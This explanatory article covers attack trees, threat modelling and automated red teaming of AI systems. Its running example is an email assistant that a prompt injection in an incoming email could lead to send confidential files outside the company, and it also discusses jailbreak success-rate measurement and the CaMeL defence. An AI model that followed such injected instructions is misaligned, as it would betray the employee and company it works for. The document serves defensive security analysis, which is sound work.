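# Automated Attack Trees and Red Teaming for AI Systems: How They Work and What They Miss

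## Threat models, attack trees and red teaming

Threat modelling means working out how someone could attack a system before anyone does. Red teaming means attacking a system on its owner's behalf to find its weaknesses. Computer security engineers developed threat modelling for ordinary software, and AI developers now combine it with red teaming before they release a model or a product that runs on one. The red team uses the threat model as a list of things to try, and its findings go back into the threat model. Software can do much of this work. Programs can list possible attacks, and language models can write attacks against other language models. It is harder to establish how much such a process misses than how much it finds.

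The example used throughout is an email assistant that a company gives its employees. It runs on a large language model, a program trained on a very large body of text to produce text in reply. The assistant reads an employee's inbox and answers questions about it. It can also send messages and attach files, some of which are confidential.

### What a threat model contains

A threat model is a written account of what the owner wants to protect, from whom, and how an attacker could reach it. The "from whom" part is easy to skip. Schneier (1999) complained in *Attack Trees* that "security" means little until someone asks "Secure from whom?" and "Secure for how long?" Organised criminals can pay for expensive attacks and will risk prison. Bored graduate students usually won't use bribery or blackmail, so a defender who worries only about them can ignore those routes.

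For the email assistant, the things to protect are the confidential files and the employee's ability to send mail in their own name. The possible attackers include someone with a stolen password, a colleague with legitimate access, and an outsider who knows only the employee's address. The outsider would be the weakest of the three against an ordinary mail program, but here they can put text in front of the model just by sending an email.

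### Attack trees

An attack tree is a diagram of the routes in a threat model. The root is the attacker's goal, the branches split that goal into sub-goals, and the leaves are the steps that the tree's author chose not to split further. Schneier's example is a safe, which an attacker can open by picking the lock, learning the combination, cutting it open, or arranging for it to be installed badly. The attacker can learn the combination by finding it written down or by getting it from the owner, and the second option splits further into several methods.

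Three kinds of node do the splitting:

- An OR node lists alternatives. The attacker needs only one of the children, like the four ways into the safe.
- An AND node lists steps that the attacker must all complete, in any order. To overhear the combination, an eavesdropper has to listen to the conversation and also get the owner to say the numbers aloud.
- A SAND node (sequential AND) lists steps that the attacker must all complete in a fixed order.

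Schneier's trees had only OR and AND nodes. Many people later added ordering informally, and *Attack Trees with Sequential Conjunction* (Jhawar, Kordy and colleagues, 2015) gave the SAND (sequential AND) node its first precise mathematical meaning. In the paper's example, an attacker must gain an ordinary user's privileges on a file server before exploiting a flaw that gives full control.

The tree for the email assistant, with the goal at the top, looks like this:

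- **Goal: a confidential file goes to someone outside the company** (OR)
  - The attacker signs in with stolen credentials and sends the file.
  - An insider sends the file.
  - The attacker uses a prompt injection (SAND):
    1. The attacker's text reaches the inbox.
    2. The model follows the instructions in that text.
    3. The mail system allows the send.

In a prompt injection, someone plants instructions in text that a model reads, and the model follows them against the wishes of its user or developer. The steps must happen in this order because the model can't follow text that hasn't arrived, and there is nothing to allow until the model tries to send. The author could break any branch down further, and where to stop is a judgement call. For example, "Stolen credentials" might become a SAND node with one child for obtaining the password and another for getting past the second login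 check.

Audinot, Pinchinat and Kordy (2017), in *Is my attack tree correct?*, point out that the short labels in attack trees usually name what the attacker wants to reach but leave out the situation the attacker starts from. "The mail system allows the send" could describe an assistant that sends messages by itself or one that waits for the employee to press a button. Audinot and colleagues replace the labels with formal descriptions that a program can check against a model of the system.

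Shostack's textbook chapter, also called *Attack Trees* (2014), describes such trees as a way to find threats, a way to organise threats found by other means, or both. Schneier's method for finding threats is to list the attacker's goals, try to think of every attack on each one, give the tree to someone else to add to, and repeat, possibly for months. He adds that there is "always the chance that you forgot about an attack", and the diagram does not show where a branch is missing.

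### Passing values up the tree

Once the tree exists, an analyst can put a number on each leaf and calculate a number for the root. The rules depend on what the numbers mean. These are the common ones, from Schneier, from Jhawar and colleagues and from Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg, Budde and Stoelinga (2022), in *Efficient and Generic Algorithms for Quantitative Attack Tree Analysis*:

| Value | OR node | AND node | SAND node |
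| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Minimum cost | cheapest child | sum of children | sum of children |
| Minimum time | fastest child | slowest child, if the steps run in parallel | sum of children |
| Probability of the likeliest attack | highest child | product of children | product of children |

Calculating the minimum attack time shows why AND and SAND need separate rules. In Jhawar and colleagues' file server example, one route has three ordered steps that take 3, 5 and 7 units of time, or 15 in total. The other has two steps of 8 and 9 units that the attacker can carry out at the same time, so it takes 9, which is the minimum. If the analyst wrongly treated those two steps as ordered, that route would take 17 and the minimum would be 15.

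Costs are useful for judging defences. In Schneier's safe example, the cheapest attack that needs no special equipment is a $20,000 bribe to someone who knows the combination. Suppose the owner pays that person more, which raises the cost of the bribe to $80,000. The cost at the root rises by only $40,000, to $60,000, because hiring thugs to threaten the person is now the cheapest route.

Now take probabilities for the email assistant. All the figures here are made up for illustration. Say the attacker's text reaches the inbox with probability 0.9, the model follows it with probability 0.05, and the mail system allows the send with probability 0.8. The injection route then succeeds with probability

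0.9 × 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.036, or 3.6%.

If stolen credentials would work 2% of the time and an insider 1%, the OR rule in the table gives the root 3.6%, the success probability of the most likely single attack. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues separately calculate the chance that at least one route works when attackers try all of them. For two branches, they add the probabilities and subtract the probability that both succeed. If the assistant's three routes are independent, the chance that at least one works is about 6.5%.

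That condition can fail within the tree. *A Unified Compositional View of Attack Tree Metrics* (Peterseim and Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg, 2025) describes an office with a turnstile and a locked door. A forged badge costs $100 and opens both. Distracting the guard at the turnstile costs $30, and following an employee through the door costs $80. An analyst who evaluates the branches separately picks the cheaper option at each barrier and gets $30 + $80 = $110, but the true minimum is $100, the price of one badge. The email assistant may well have a similar shared step if the insider and the injected model must both get past the same outgoing filter. A flaw in that filter would help both, so a calculation that treats the branches as separate will get the combined risk wrong.

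### Repeated tries and the independence assumption

So far the attacker has had one go. Email is cheap, though, and an attacker whose first text fails can send another. If each try succeeds with probability p, and the tries are independent, the chance that at least one of K tries succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^K.

With p = 0.05 and K = 20, the chance that every try fails is 0.95 multiplied by itself 20 times, or about 0.36. The chance that the model follows at least one of the texts is therefore about 0.64. Put that in place of 0.05 and leave the other two steps alone:

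0.9 × 0.64 × 0.8 ≈ 0.46.

The route has gone from 3.6% to about 46%, and nothing about the assistant has changed. (It can't go above 72% however many tries the attacker gets, because delivery and the outgoing filter together still stop 28% of attacks.)

The calculation makes two assumptions, one more reliable than the other. Multiplying the probabilities along the steps is fairly safe if each one is the chance that the step succeeds given that the earlier steps have succeeded. The 0.8 must therefore be the chance that the system allows a send attempted by an injected model, not the chance that it allows outgoing mail in general.

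Treating the tries as independent, each with the same 5% chance of success, is much less reliable. Many companies might use the assistant, each with its own settings, and 5% might be the average across all of them. If every company's assistant has a 5% chance of giving way on each try, at least one of 20 tries succeeds 64% of the time. If half of the assistants have a 10% chance and the rest never give way, the figure is 44%. If one assistant in twenty always gives way and the others never do, the figure is 5%, the same as for one try. A single-try test would give 5% in all three cases.

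Real models show this unevenness. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, gave 100 harmful requests to versions of Meta's Llama 2 model and sampled many responses to each. As they made the responses more random, the average chance of success on a single try stayed near 20% over most of the range. But the chance of at least one success in 49 tries rose, because more requests went from almost no chance of success to a small one.

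Tests of agents, which are models that can take actions such as sending mail, provide similar evidence. Weights & Biases' *US AISI's findings on agent hijacking evaluations* reports that when the US AI Safety Institute, a government testing body, repeated its attacks, their average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. If every attempt had an independent 57% chance of success, two attempts would already succeed about 82% of the time. The lower observed rate suggests that attacks succeed easily on some tasks and hardly ever on others.

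In those examples the formula overstates the attacker's chances, but it can also understate them. When an attacker studies each failure and improves the next text, p rises, so no fixed value fits every attempt.

### Red teaming as a loop

Automated red teaming has three parts: the target, which is the model or system under test; the attacker, a model or program that writes attacks; and the judge, a model or program that decides whether an attack worked. People can also act as the attacker or the judge. For the email assistant, the attacker writes an email and places it in a test inbox, which the target reads while doing some ordinary task. The judge then checks whether the confidential file went to an outside address. In an adaptive attack, the attacker uses the target's response to revise the email and tries again until an attack works or the attempt budget (the number of tries allowed for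 each test case) runs out.

Three names for attacks come up constantly, and they overlap:

- An **adversarial example** is an input that someone has deliberately made to cause a model to fail. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, has a slightly narrower definition, a modified sample that makes a model misclassify or misbehave once it is in use.
- A **jailbreak** is an input that makes a model produce what its developer trained it to refuse. The person typing is usually the attacker.
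- A **prompt injection** exploits the fact that an application joins text from untrusted sources to instructions from its designer, and the model receives both as one stream. In the email assistant, the person at the keyboard is the victim. NIST calls this kind "indirect", because the attacker controls something the model reads and never talks to the model.

The usual summary of a red-teaming run is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of test cases in which an attack worked. The rate depends on what counts as a test case. Suppose a team tests the assistant with 100 confidential files and sends 20 emails for each, and 100 of the 2,000 emails succeed. The ASR is 5% if counted by email, but if counted by file it could be anywhere from 5% (all the successes involved the same five files) to 100% (every file leaked once). Chouldechova and colleagues note that published ASRs mostly count goals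 met rather than successful attempts, so the number of tries per goal can greatly affect the result.

Chouldechova and colleagues describe a published comparison that reported an attack success rate (ASR) of 89% for one jailbreak method and 31% for a rival. The 89% came from picking the best of 392 responses to each request, and the 31% from a single response. With 392 independent tries, a 1% chance of success per try gives a 98% chance of at least one success. In their own test, they put 160 requests to a small Llama 2 model 50 times each, with no jailbreak and the randomness turned up. For 83% of the requests, the judge counted at least one response as a success. The best of 17 jailbreak methods in an earlier study of the same model had scored 88%, though with a different judge. An ASR is close to uninterpretable without the number of attempts allowed, and NIST likewise advises that testing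 over several attempts may give more realistic results.

A model can also have a low attack success rate and still be vulnerable. In one public competition described by NIST, over 400 people made more than 250,000 attempts to hijack agents running on 13 leading models. Most attempts failed, but at least one succeeded against every model. For a company deciding whether its assistant can leak a file, knowing that an attack can succeed may matter more than knowing how often it does.

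The judge adds errors of its own. If α is the true success rate, the ASR that a judge reports will on average be

(share of real successes it catches) × α + (share of failures it wrongly counts as successes) × (1 − α).

In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems both have a true rate of 50%, and the judge is right 80% of the time on each. The measured rates are 60% and 46% because the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on the two systems. The problem gets worse when successes are rare. If the true rate is 1%, a judge that catches 90% of successes and wrongly flags 5% of failures will give a measured rate of nearly 6%. Success is easier to check for the email assistant, because a program can inspect the outgoing mail to see whether the file was sent. Deciding whether an answer was harmful is much harder.

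### Why one leaf needs trial and error

In the injection route, the mail system's rule about outside recipients is conventional software. Someone wrote down what it should do, so an engineer can read the rule and the code, reason about every kind of message it will handle, and find the gaps. The code may still have bugs, but the engineer can check it against the specification.

An analyst can't honestly write "impossible" beside the leaf at which the model follows the text, as one could after researching a leaf in the tree for Schneier's safe. A language model accepts any text. Its developer trained it to behave in certain ways, but no document lists what it will do with each possible email, and an engineer can't read the billions of numbers inside it as rules to find out in advance. Nor can anyone try every email. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10^400 different strings of 100 words,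 and although most are gibberish, gibberish sometimes works as an attack. The best available entry for this leaf is a number like 0.05, based on how the model responded to the texts that somebody thought to try, and the next attacker can send a different one.

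## Deriving attack trees from a formal model of the system

If someone first writes an exact description of the system, called the system model, a program can compute the attack tree, so an analyst doesn't have to draw it by hand. The system model lists the states the system can be in and the moves that lead from one state to another. The program searches the model and finds every sequence of moves that ends with the attacker's goal, but it misses any attack that depends on a state or move the model leaves out.

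### From states and moves to a tree

A common system model is a transition system, which consists of states, moves between them, and labels for the facts that hold in each state. Audinot and colleagues work through an example for a building with a safe. Door 1 leads from the street into Room 1, and Door 2 leads from there into Room 2, which contains the safe and has a window. Both doors are locked. A camera in Room 1 watches Door 2, but an intruder can switch it off by hand.

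Eight variables describe a state. One is the attacker's position (outside, Room 1 or Room 2). The other seven are yes/no facts: whether the window is open, whether each of the two doors is locked, whether the attacker has each of the two keys, whether the camera is on, and whether it has detected the attacker. That makes 3 × 2^7 = 384 possible combinations, and the worked example uses ten of them.

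The attacker's goal consists of a precondition and a postcondition. The precondition is that the attacker is outside without keys, both doors are locked and the camera is on. The postcondition is that the attacker is in Room 2 and the camera has not detected them. An attack is any path (a sequence of moves) from a state that meets the precondition to a state that meets the postcondition. The analyst leaves the window out of the precondition because they can't predict whether it will be open, so the search has to cover both cases.

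Audinot and colleagues show three such paths. If the window is open, the attacker climbs through it. Otherwise the attacker takes Key 1, unlocks Door 1, enters Room 1, switches off the camera, takes Key 2, unlocks Door 2 and enters Room 2. The third path is the same as the second, except that the attacker takes Key 2 before switching off the camera.

To turn these paths into a tree, a program can put all three under an OR node and write each one as a SAND list of its moves, which gives 15 leaves. The two routes through the doors differ only in the order of two moves, so the program can merge them:

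- **Goal: reach Room 2 undetected** (OR)
  - The attacker climbs through the open window.
  - The attacker goes through the doors (SAND):
    1. Take Key 1.
    2. Unlock Door 1.
    3. Enter Room 1.
    4. Switch off the camera and take Key 2, in either order (AND).
    5. Unlock Door 2.
    6. Enter Room 2.

The merged tree describes the same three attacks with eight leaves, but other trees would also work. Audinot and colleagues' tree splits the door route into deactivating the camera and reaching Room 2, which is arguably more useful to whoever guards the building.

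### What each method needs as input

Some of the early work produced graphs instead of trees. *Two Formal Analyses of Attack Graphs* (Jha, Sheyner and Wing, 2002) defines an attack graph as a compact picture of all the paths that end with the intruder's success. Red teams used to draw these graphs by hand, which became impractical beyond about a hundred nodes, according to *Automated Generation and Analysis of Attack Graphs* (Sheyner, Haines and colleagues, 2002). To compute a graph instead, Jha, Sheyner and Wing write a safety rule that the intruder's success would break, for example that the intruder never gains control of a certain server. They give the rule to a model checker, a program that tests whether any sequence of moves can break it, and each sequence that does is an attack.

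According to *A Survey of Automatic Generation of Attack Trees and Attack Graphs* (Konsta, Spiga and colleagues, 2023), this method needs a description of the computers on the network, the connections and trust relationships between them, the actions available to the intruder, and the intrusion detection system. Sheyner and colleagues tried the method on a small example network.

Vigo, Nielson and Nielson (2014) start from a program in a process calculus, a notation for processes that exchange messages, and a point in that program that the attacker wants to reach. As Konsta and colleagues describe it, the analysis works backwards from that point and collects the conditions that the messages must meet for the attacker to reach it. The result is a logical formula made of "and" and "or", which is easy to read as a tree.

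ATSyRA is a tool for physical sites such as military buildings, and its developers describe the approach in *Towards Synthesis of Attack Trees for Supporting Computer-Aided Risk Analysis* (Pinchinat, Acher and Vojtisek, 2014). The user describes the site and what the attacker can do, and a model checker finds the attacks as sequences of elementary actions. The user also supplies high-level actions, which the tool uses to group the elementary ones into a readable tree. Audinot and colleagues, who were developing the tool further, report that in their experience the complexity made full automation impossible, so an expert had to do some of the splitting by hand.

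Attack trees can also be generated without a system model. *Library-based Attack Tree Synthesis* (Pinchinat, Schwarzentruber and Lê Cong, 2020) describes a method that uses a library of rules for splitting goals and a record of one attack, such as a log file. In the paper's museum example, one rule splits stealing a painting into disabling the cameras, entering and taking the painting. Two more rules give ways to disable the cameras, either by hacking both of them or by going to the control centre and setting off a bomb. The program looks for a tree that follows the rules and accounts for the recorded attack, much as a parser uses a grammar to work out the structure of a sentence. This problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in the worst case, but it becomes manageable if the AND rules have a limited number of children. The tree may also describe variants of the recorded attack,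 but it can't contain a kind of step that is missing from the library.

Gadyatskaya, Mauw and colleagues (2023), in *Automated generation of attack trees with optimal shape and labelling*, concentrate on the last stage, combining the attacks into a tree. Their algorithm takes a list of attacks, a list of goals, and a record of which attacks achieve which goals, all drawn from a system model. It keeps the tree small by making steps shared by several attacks appear only once, much as ab + ac factors into a(b + c). It also gives every inner node a label that fits the attacks below it as closely as possible. Vigo's trees have no labels on their inner nodes, and Gadyatskaya and colleagues point out that this makes them unsuitable for reading from the top down.

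Methods that search all the states run into trouble on large systems, because every extra yes/no fact doubles the number of possible combinations. Twenty more facts would take the building from 384 to about 400 million. Konsta and colleagues warn that this growth may rule out model checking for real systems, while template libraries can give incomplete trees if they contain too few templates. (A language model can write a tree from a plain description of the system and avoids both problems, but it provides no proof that the tree is right.)

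### When a tree is correct

Given a system model, a program can also check a tree that somebody drew by hand or borrowed from a library. Audinot and colleagues label every node with a goal in the form described above, a precondition and a postcondition. For each node that has children, they compare two sets of paths in the system model:

- The **goal paths** lead from the node's precondition to its postcondition.
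- The **child paths** fit the children's goals, combined as the node requires. Under an OR node, a path has to achieve one child's goal. Under a SAND node, it has to split into consecutive pieces that achieve the children's goals in order. Under an AND node, the pieces can overlap, but together they have to cover every move in the path.

They define five properties:

| Property | Condition | What it rules out | Difficulty of checking an AND node |
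| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Admissibility | Every goal, and every combination of children, has at least one path | Useless nodes | NP-complete |
| Meet | At least one path is in both sets | Children unrelated to the goal | NP-complete |
| Under-Match | Every child path is a goal path | Spurious attacks | co-NP-complete |
| Over-Match | Every goal path is a child path | Missing attacks | in co-NP |
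| Match | The two sets are the same | Spurious and missing attacks | in co-NP |

A defender mainly needs Over-Match, since a countermeasure designed from an incomplete tree may leave a route open. Under-Match is enough for someone who only wants to find a vulnerability, because it ensures that every attack the tree describes works in the system model. Both properties matter for the calculations in the previous section. If the tree omits the cheapest attack, the minimum cost at the root comes out too high and the owner feels safer than they should. A spurious attack that looks cheap makes the minimum too low, and the owner may pay to block something that nobody can do.

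Experts usually build trees from example scenarios, so Audinot and colleagues expect hand-made trees to have Meet and only rarely Match. Even their own tree for the building lacks Match at its door branch. That branch's goal starts with the window closed, but its subgoal of deactivating the camera can start in any state. A path on which the window starts open and later closes, and the attacker enters through the doors, fits the subgoals but not the branch's goal. The branch therefore has Over-Match without Under-Match. This is a technicality, since the attacker still reaches the safe.

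They produce a more serious failure by adding a window to the roof of Room 2 and a move that lets the attacker climb in when it is open. They then test a tree whose two branches both assume that the roof window is closed. The tree misses the attack through the roof, which achieves the root goal but fits neither branch. It therefore fails Over-Match, though it still has Under-Match.

For OR and SAND nodes, a program can check all five properties in polynomial time, meaning that the work grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size. An OR node is especially easy because a goal constrains only the two ends of a path. The program takes each state that meets the precondition, finds all the states reachable from it that meet the postcondition, and checks that some child's goal accepts the same start and end. (The input here is the whole transition system, so this is little comfort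 if there are 400 million states.)

AND nodes are harder because one path has to achieve all the children at once. Audinot and colleagues prove this using satisfiability, the standard hard problem of setting variables to true or false so that every clause in a list holds. They build a transition system in which each move sets one variable, and each child of the AND node stands for one clause. A path that achieves all the children therefore satisfies every clause. For Over-Match at an AND node, a missed path is quick to verify once found, but showing that none exists may take very long.

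"Completeness" has another meaning in some of this literature. In *Attack Trees in Isabelle*, Kammüller (2018) used a proof assistant, a program that checks every step of a mathematical proof, to prove that attack trees are correct and complete with respect to a transition system. Correctness means that a valid tree always corresponds to a path that reaches the goal. Completeness means that if the goal is reachable from the starting states, some valid tree for it exists. This is a useful guarantee for the method, but an analyst still needs Over-Match to conclude that a particular tree contains every attack.

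### A narrower definition of missing attacks

Many attack trees have leaves that name actions, such as "disable alarm 1", but no formal goal at the root. Without that goal, a program can't tell which other paths in the system count as attacks. *Attack trees: a notion of missing attacks* (Pinchinat, Fila and colleagues, 2019) therefore uses the attacks already in the tree to define a missing one. A missing attack is a path that is not in the tree, visits no state twice, starts in a state where some attack in the tree starts, and ends in a state where some attack in the tree ends.

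In one example, an attacker faces two alarms and can disable each one separately or shut down the power, which stops both. The tree consists of one leaf, "disable alarm 1". Cutting the power counts as missing from the tree because it starts and ends in the same states as attacks that the tree covers. If the defender protected only against that leaf, the attacker could still silence alarm 1 by cutting the power.

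The definition yields warnings, and an expert has to decide whether each path is really an attack. The definition also misses some attacks. Suppose the tree for the email assistant covers only stolen credentials. The program would flag the insider's route because it starts and ends in the same states as the stolen-credentials attack (the file safe inside the company, then the file outside). If the attacker instead got the assistant to send a false payment request in the employee's name, the path would end in a different state, and the program would flag it only if another attack in the tree ended there.

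Finding missing attacks in this sense is difficult too. Even deciding whether a given sequence of actions is in a tree is NP-complete, because one action can serve several leaves. Pinchinat, Fila and colleagues built a prototype that performs this check. They also prove that deciding whether any attack is missing is at least as hard as every problem in co-NP.

### Completeness is relative to the system model

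All these checks compare a tree with a system model, not with the real building. In the version without a roof window, Audinot and colleagues' tree has Match at its root. If the real building had a roof window that the analyst left out of the model, the proof would still be valid, but a burglar could come in through the roof. Pinchinat, Fila and colleagues acknowledge that their notion of a missing attack also depends on the system model, and that getting the model right is a separate task that comes first.

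Such a proof is still useful because it lets a reviewer check that the system model contains every relevant state and move, instead of trying to think of every attack. This is often easier, because there may be a floor plan or source code to compare the system model with. For the email assistant, the reviewer could check the actions that the software lets the assistant take, the rules of the mail system and the list of people with accounts. The check goes out of date when the system changes. If the company connects the assistant to employees' calendars, for example, it adds moves that the old system model lacks, and someone has to update the system model and compute the tree again.

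### When one component is a language model

The injection route in the email assistant depends on what a language model does with a piece of text. A small system model is enough to show the difficulty. Leave aside stolen credentials and insiders, and keep three yes/no facts: whether the attacker's text is in the inbox, whether the model has asked to send the file to an outside address, and whether the file has left the company. All three start as "no". There are three moves:

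1. The attacker sends the text.
2. The model asks to send the file outside.
3. The mail system carries out the request.

The mail system's code lets it act only after the model has made a request. Nothing specifies when the model might make one, so the analyst can either guess when or allow a request in every state.

Suppose the analyst guesses that the AI model outputs a request to send the file only when the attacker's text is in the inbox. Every path to the goal in the system model then contains the attacker's email, the request and the send, in that order, so the three-step branch from the hand-drawn tree has the Match property. But the AI model might also respond to text in a shared document, or attach the wrong file with no attacker involved. The system model doesn't contain those routes, so no check against it can reveal them.

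A more optimistic guess does more harm. The analyst might try 20 injected emails, see the model ignore them all, and delete the request from the system model. No path then leads to the goal, and the program proves that the assistant can't leak the file. But if the model follows 5% of such emails, 20 independent tries will still all fail about 36% of the time, as calculated earlier.

The alternative is to let the language model request any action at any time. Audinot and colleagues do much the same with the window by leaving it unspecified. Pinchinat, Fila and colleagues describe an extreme version, a "universal" system with a single state in which every action is always possible. It would be useless for describing the whole email assistant, since it would allow every sequence of actions. It works for the language model alone because the mail system's rules still apply.

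With this change, the model can ask to send the file before any hostile email has arrived. The three-step branch doesn't cover that path, so it fails Over-Match. The branch that has Match is shorter:

- **Goal: the file leaves the company by way of the assistant** (SAND)
  1. The model asks to send the file to an outside address.
  2. The mail system carries out the request.

The tree is now complete with respect to the AI model's behaviour. An injected email, a shared document, a misread question or a string of gibberish might cause the request, but the file has to pass through the same two steps in each case. This guarantee covers only the actions included in the system model. For example, if the mail window automatically loads images from web addresses that the AI model writes, the file's contents could leave inside such an address, and the tree will miss this route unless somebody thinks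 to add that action to the system model.

This version can also prove that no path leads to the attacker's goal, which testing can't do. If the mail system refuses to send confidential files to outside addresses, no such path exists, whatever the model outputs. An engineer has to verify the mail system but doesn't need to know anything about the model. The restriction also blocks some legitimate uses, such as sending a contract to an outside lawyer. The company could let the employee approve those messages instead, but the tree would then include the approval as a step, and the analyst would again have to guess what the employee will do or assume they could approve anything.

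The analyst gives up any estimate of how likely an attack is. The two-step tree is the same whether the model obeys half of all injected emails or one in a million, so the 5% in the earlier calculation could not have come from the tree.

A stricter definition of an attack doesn't supply the number either. *Adversarial Formal Semantics of Attack Trees and Related Problems* (Brihaye, Pinchinat and Terefenko, 2022) distinguishes a path that works if the attacker is lucky from a strategy that works whatever the environment does. In its example, a thief wants to enter a building with two outside doors and one guard, who can watch only one door at a time. If the thief commits to Door 1, success depends on luck, because the guard may go there and stay. If the thief instead waits for the guard to choose a door and then takes the other, the plan always works.

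If we treat the language model as part of the environment, free to output anything, the attacker could reach the file with luck but has no guaranteed strategy, because the model may follow the injected text or ignore every text it gets. This is true of almost any assistant that can send mail, so it doesn't help a company choose between two models, and the company has to test them.

Some AI agents are designed on the assumption that a model may output anything. CaMeL, presented in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025), divides the work between two language models. A planning model receives only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. A reading model processes untrusted text, such as emails, and can't take actions. Conventional software runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from, and checks a security policy before each action.

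Suppose the employee asks the assistant to send the budget to the address in Anna's last email. The planning model writes the steps: find the email, extract the address, attach the budget, and send it. The reading model might return any address, including an attacker's, so the software treats its answer as untrusted. An email containing injected instructions can't add a step, because the planning model never receives it. But it can supply a false address, and only the policy can stop the assistant from sending the budget there.

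The planning model gets more trust than the reading model because the request is assumed to come from the employee. That assumption fails if the employee pastes a stranger's text into the request. An attacker can also get the budget without violating the policy if the policy lets confidential files go to any address found in the inbox.

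## Writing attack trees with language models

Most software never gets a formal system model, but a language model can draft an attack tree without one, in minutes, from source code, a diagram or a few paragraphs of description. The draft comes without a proof, so these tools have to be judged by tests. Published tests measure the quality of a tool's output much better than they measure its omissions.

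### The catalogues behind the tools

Most tools give the model a catalogue of known threats to work from, or use one to label the results. *STRIDE-GPT*, for example, combines STRIDE with two catalogues from MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, and a list from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes software security guidance. These are the main catalogues, each with an entry that fits the email assistant:

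| Catalogue | What it classifies | Version | Entry for the email assistant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| STRIDE | Six kinds of security failure | No versions | Information disclosure |
| MITRE ATT&CK | What attackers do to organisations' computer systems | v20, October 2026 | Valid Accounts (signing in with stolen credentials) |
| MITRE ATLAS | What attackers do to systems that contain AI | Monthly; figures below are for May 2026 | LLM Prompt Injection |
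| OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications | The main risks in products built on language models | v2.0, 2025 | Excessive Agency |
| OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications | The main risks in AI agents | 2026 | Agent Goal Hijack |
| NIST AI 100-2 | Attacks on AI, by type of system and by the attacker's goals, access and knowledge | 2025 | Indirect prompt injection |

STRIDE stands for spoofing, tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg developed it, according to *Advanced Security Threat Modelling for Blockchain-Based FinTech Applications* (2023). An analyst draws a data-flow diagram of the system's parts and the data moving between them, then asks which of the six threats could occur at each point. The list of threats therefore grows quickly with the size of the system.

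In the email assistant, it makes sense to ask about "tampering" in the flow of text from the inbox to the model, because any outsider can add to that flow by sending an email. But STRIDE doesn't identify the specific attack, so an analyst who had never heard of prompt injection might note that the mail travels over an encrypted connection and move on. *ThreMoLIA* (2025) warns that ordinary security practice is likely to overlook threats specific to language models. One remedy, in *LLM in the Middle* (2025), is to reinterpret the six STRIDE categories for language-model systems and link them to OWASP's list.

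ATT&CK and ATLAS are more detailed. Both list tactics, which are the attacker's goals, such as getting in or taking data out, and techniques for achieving each one. Enterprise ATT&CK, which covers company systems, currently has 15 tactics, 227 techniques and 479 narrower sub-techniques, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2026).

ATLAS is smaller and growing faster. It had 66 techniques in September 2025 (MITRE, *Updates*, 2025) and 101 in the May 2026 release (MITRE data file, 2026). *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) describes a particular effort to cover threats against language models and agents. CyberDefenders' *MITRE ATLAS* explains that every technique is based on published research or a documented incident. This keeps speculation out, but an attack can enter the catalogue only after somebody has used it or published it.

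The OWASP lists are short rankings, so each entry is broad. Augment Code, a software company, points out that OWASP's single entry for prompt injection corresponds to three ATLAS techniques. A tool could mark the OWASP entry as covered after addressing only one of the three. NIST's taxonomy is more useful for agreeing on terms than for checking coverage.

### From source code to a set of trees

Leo, Dykyi and colleagues (2026), in *THREATFOREST*, describe a tool that they built at Amazon Web Services to turn the source code of a cloud application into attack trees. ThreatForest works in six steps:

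1. A language model reads the code repository, including the files that define the application's cloud services, and writes a summary of its components, data flows and login methods. A person can correct the summary and answer the model's follow-up questions.
2. The model writes threats to a fixed pattern: who the attacker is, what access they have, what they can do, and what harm follows. A person can remove threats, change their priority or point out missing ones.
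3. The model writes an attack tree for each threat, with AND and OR nodes. It works on all the threats in parallel.
4. A smaller model, ATTACK-BERT, matches each step in the trees to an ATT&CK technique.
5. The language model proposes mitigations for the matched techniques, using the summary and the trees as context.
6. Conventional software estimates how likely the attacker is to reach each step and compiles a report.

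Rule-based checks between the steps reject output with errors of form, such as a threat that refers to no component in the summary or a tree whose steps have no valid parent. After a rejection, the model tries again, up to a limit. These checks take little compute and give the same result every time, but they don't catch a well-formed tree that is wrong.

ATTACK-BERT does the matching by text similarity. It turns each piece of text into a vector, here a list of 768 numbers, so that texts about similar things tend to get similar vectors. If a tree step has vector a and a technique's description has vector b, their similarity is

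(a · b) / (|a| |b|).

The similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, and it equals 1 when they point the same way. ThreatForest picks the technique with the highest similarity, as long as it is at least 0.3. When Leo and colleagues checked this threshold on 1,585 steps, leaving out preconditions, 1,584 passed. At a threshold of 0.6, about half would have passed.

One of the trees, for a chatbot application, shows how matching goes wrong. The attacker is an insider who extracts personal data from stored conversations. The tree starts with the precondition that the insider has permission to use the database. ATTACK-BERT matched this to Serverless Execution, a way of running code, and the evaluation rejected the match. The evaluation accepted a match between scanning the stored conversations and Chat Messages, but that ATT&CK entry is about finding passwords that people have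 sent each other, so even this match is loose.

The probabilities in the last step need particular caution. ThreatForest calculates them without running any attacks, using features such as a step's depth in the tree, the similarity score of its match and the priority of the proposed mitigation. It sets every precondition to 1, so the insider in the chatbot example is certain to have access. If the company ran ThreatForest on the email assistant, the leaf "the model follows the instructions" would get a probability even if nobody had sent the assistant a test email.

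### More steps or better ones

Leo and colleagues tested ThreatForest on seven sample applications, including the chatbot, a healthcare analytics service and a system for car manufacturing. For each application, the language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, wrote 12 threats and, on average, 14 trees with about 240 steps in total.

A chatbot and a factory are unlikely to face exactly the same number of threats, so the count of 12 for each presumably comes from the tool's set-up. The design calls for one tree per threat, but the chatbot got only nine trees, so at least three of its threats have none.

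Three language-model raters scored the output on a scale where 0.5 means acceptable and 0.75 means good. A fourth model then checked their scores and could lower but not raise them. The averages were 0.63 for threats, 0.64 for trees and 0.68 for mitigations. The raters judged technique matches only on whether each was defensible. The average share judged defensible across the seven applications was 29%, or 27% (457 of 1,683) when all the matches are pooled. The chatbot did best, at 44%. The manufacturing system and a service for transcribing scientific meetings had the lowest figures, and many of their steps have no direct counterpart in ATT&CK.

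For comparison, the same model, with the same tools for reading the code, produced everything in a single structured answer. This baseline had no intermediate checks and no ATTACK-BERT, so the model named the techniques itself.

| Average per application | ThreatForest | Single call |
| --- | --- | --- |
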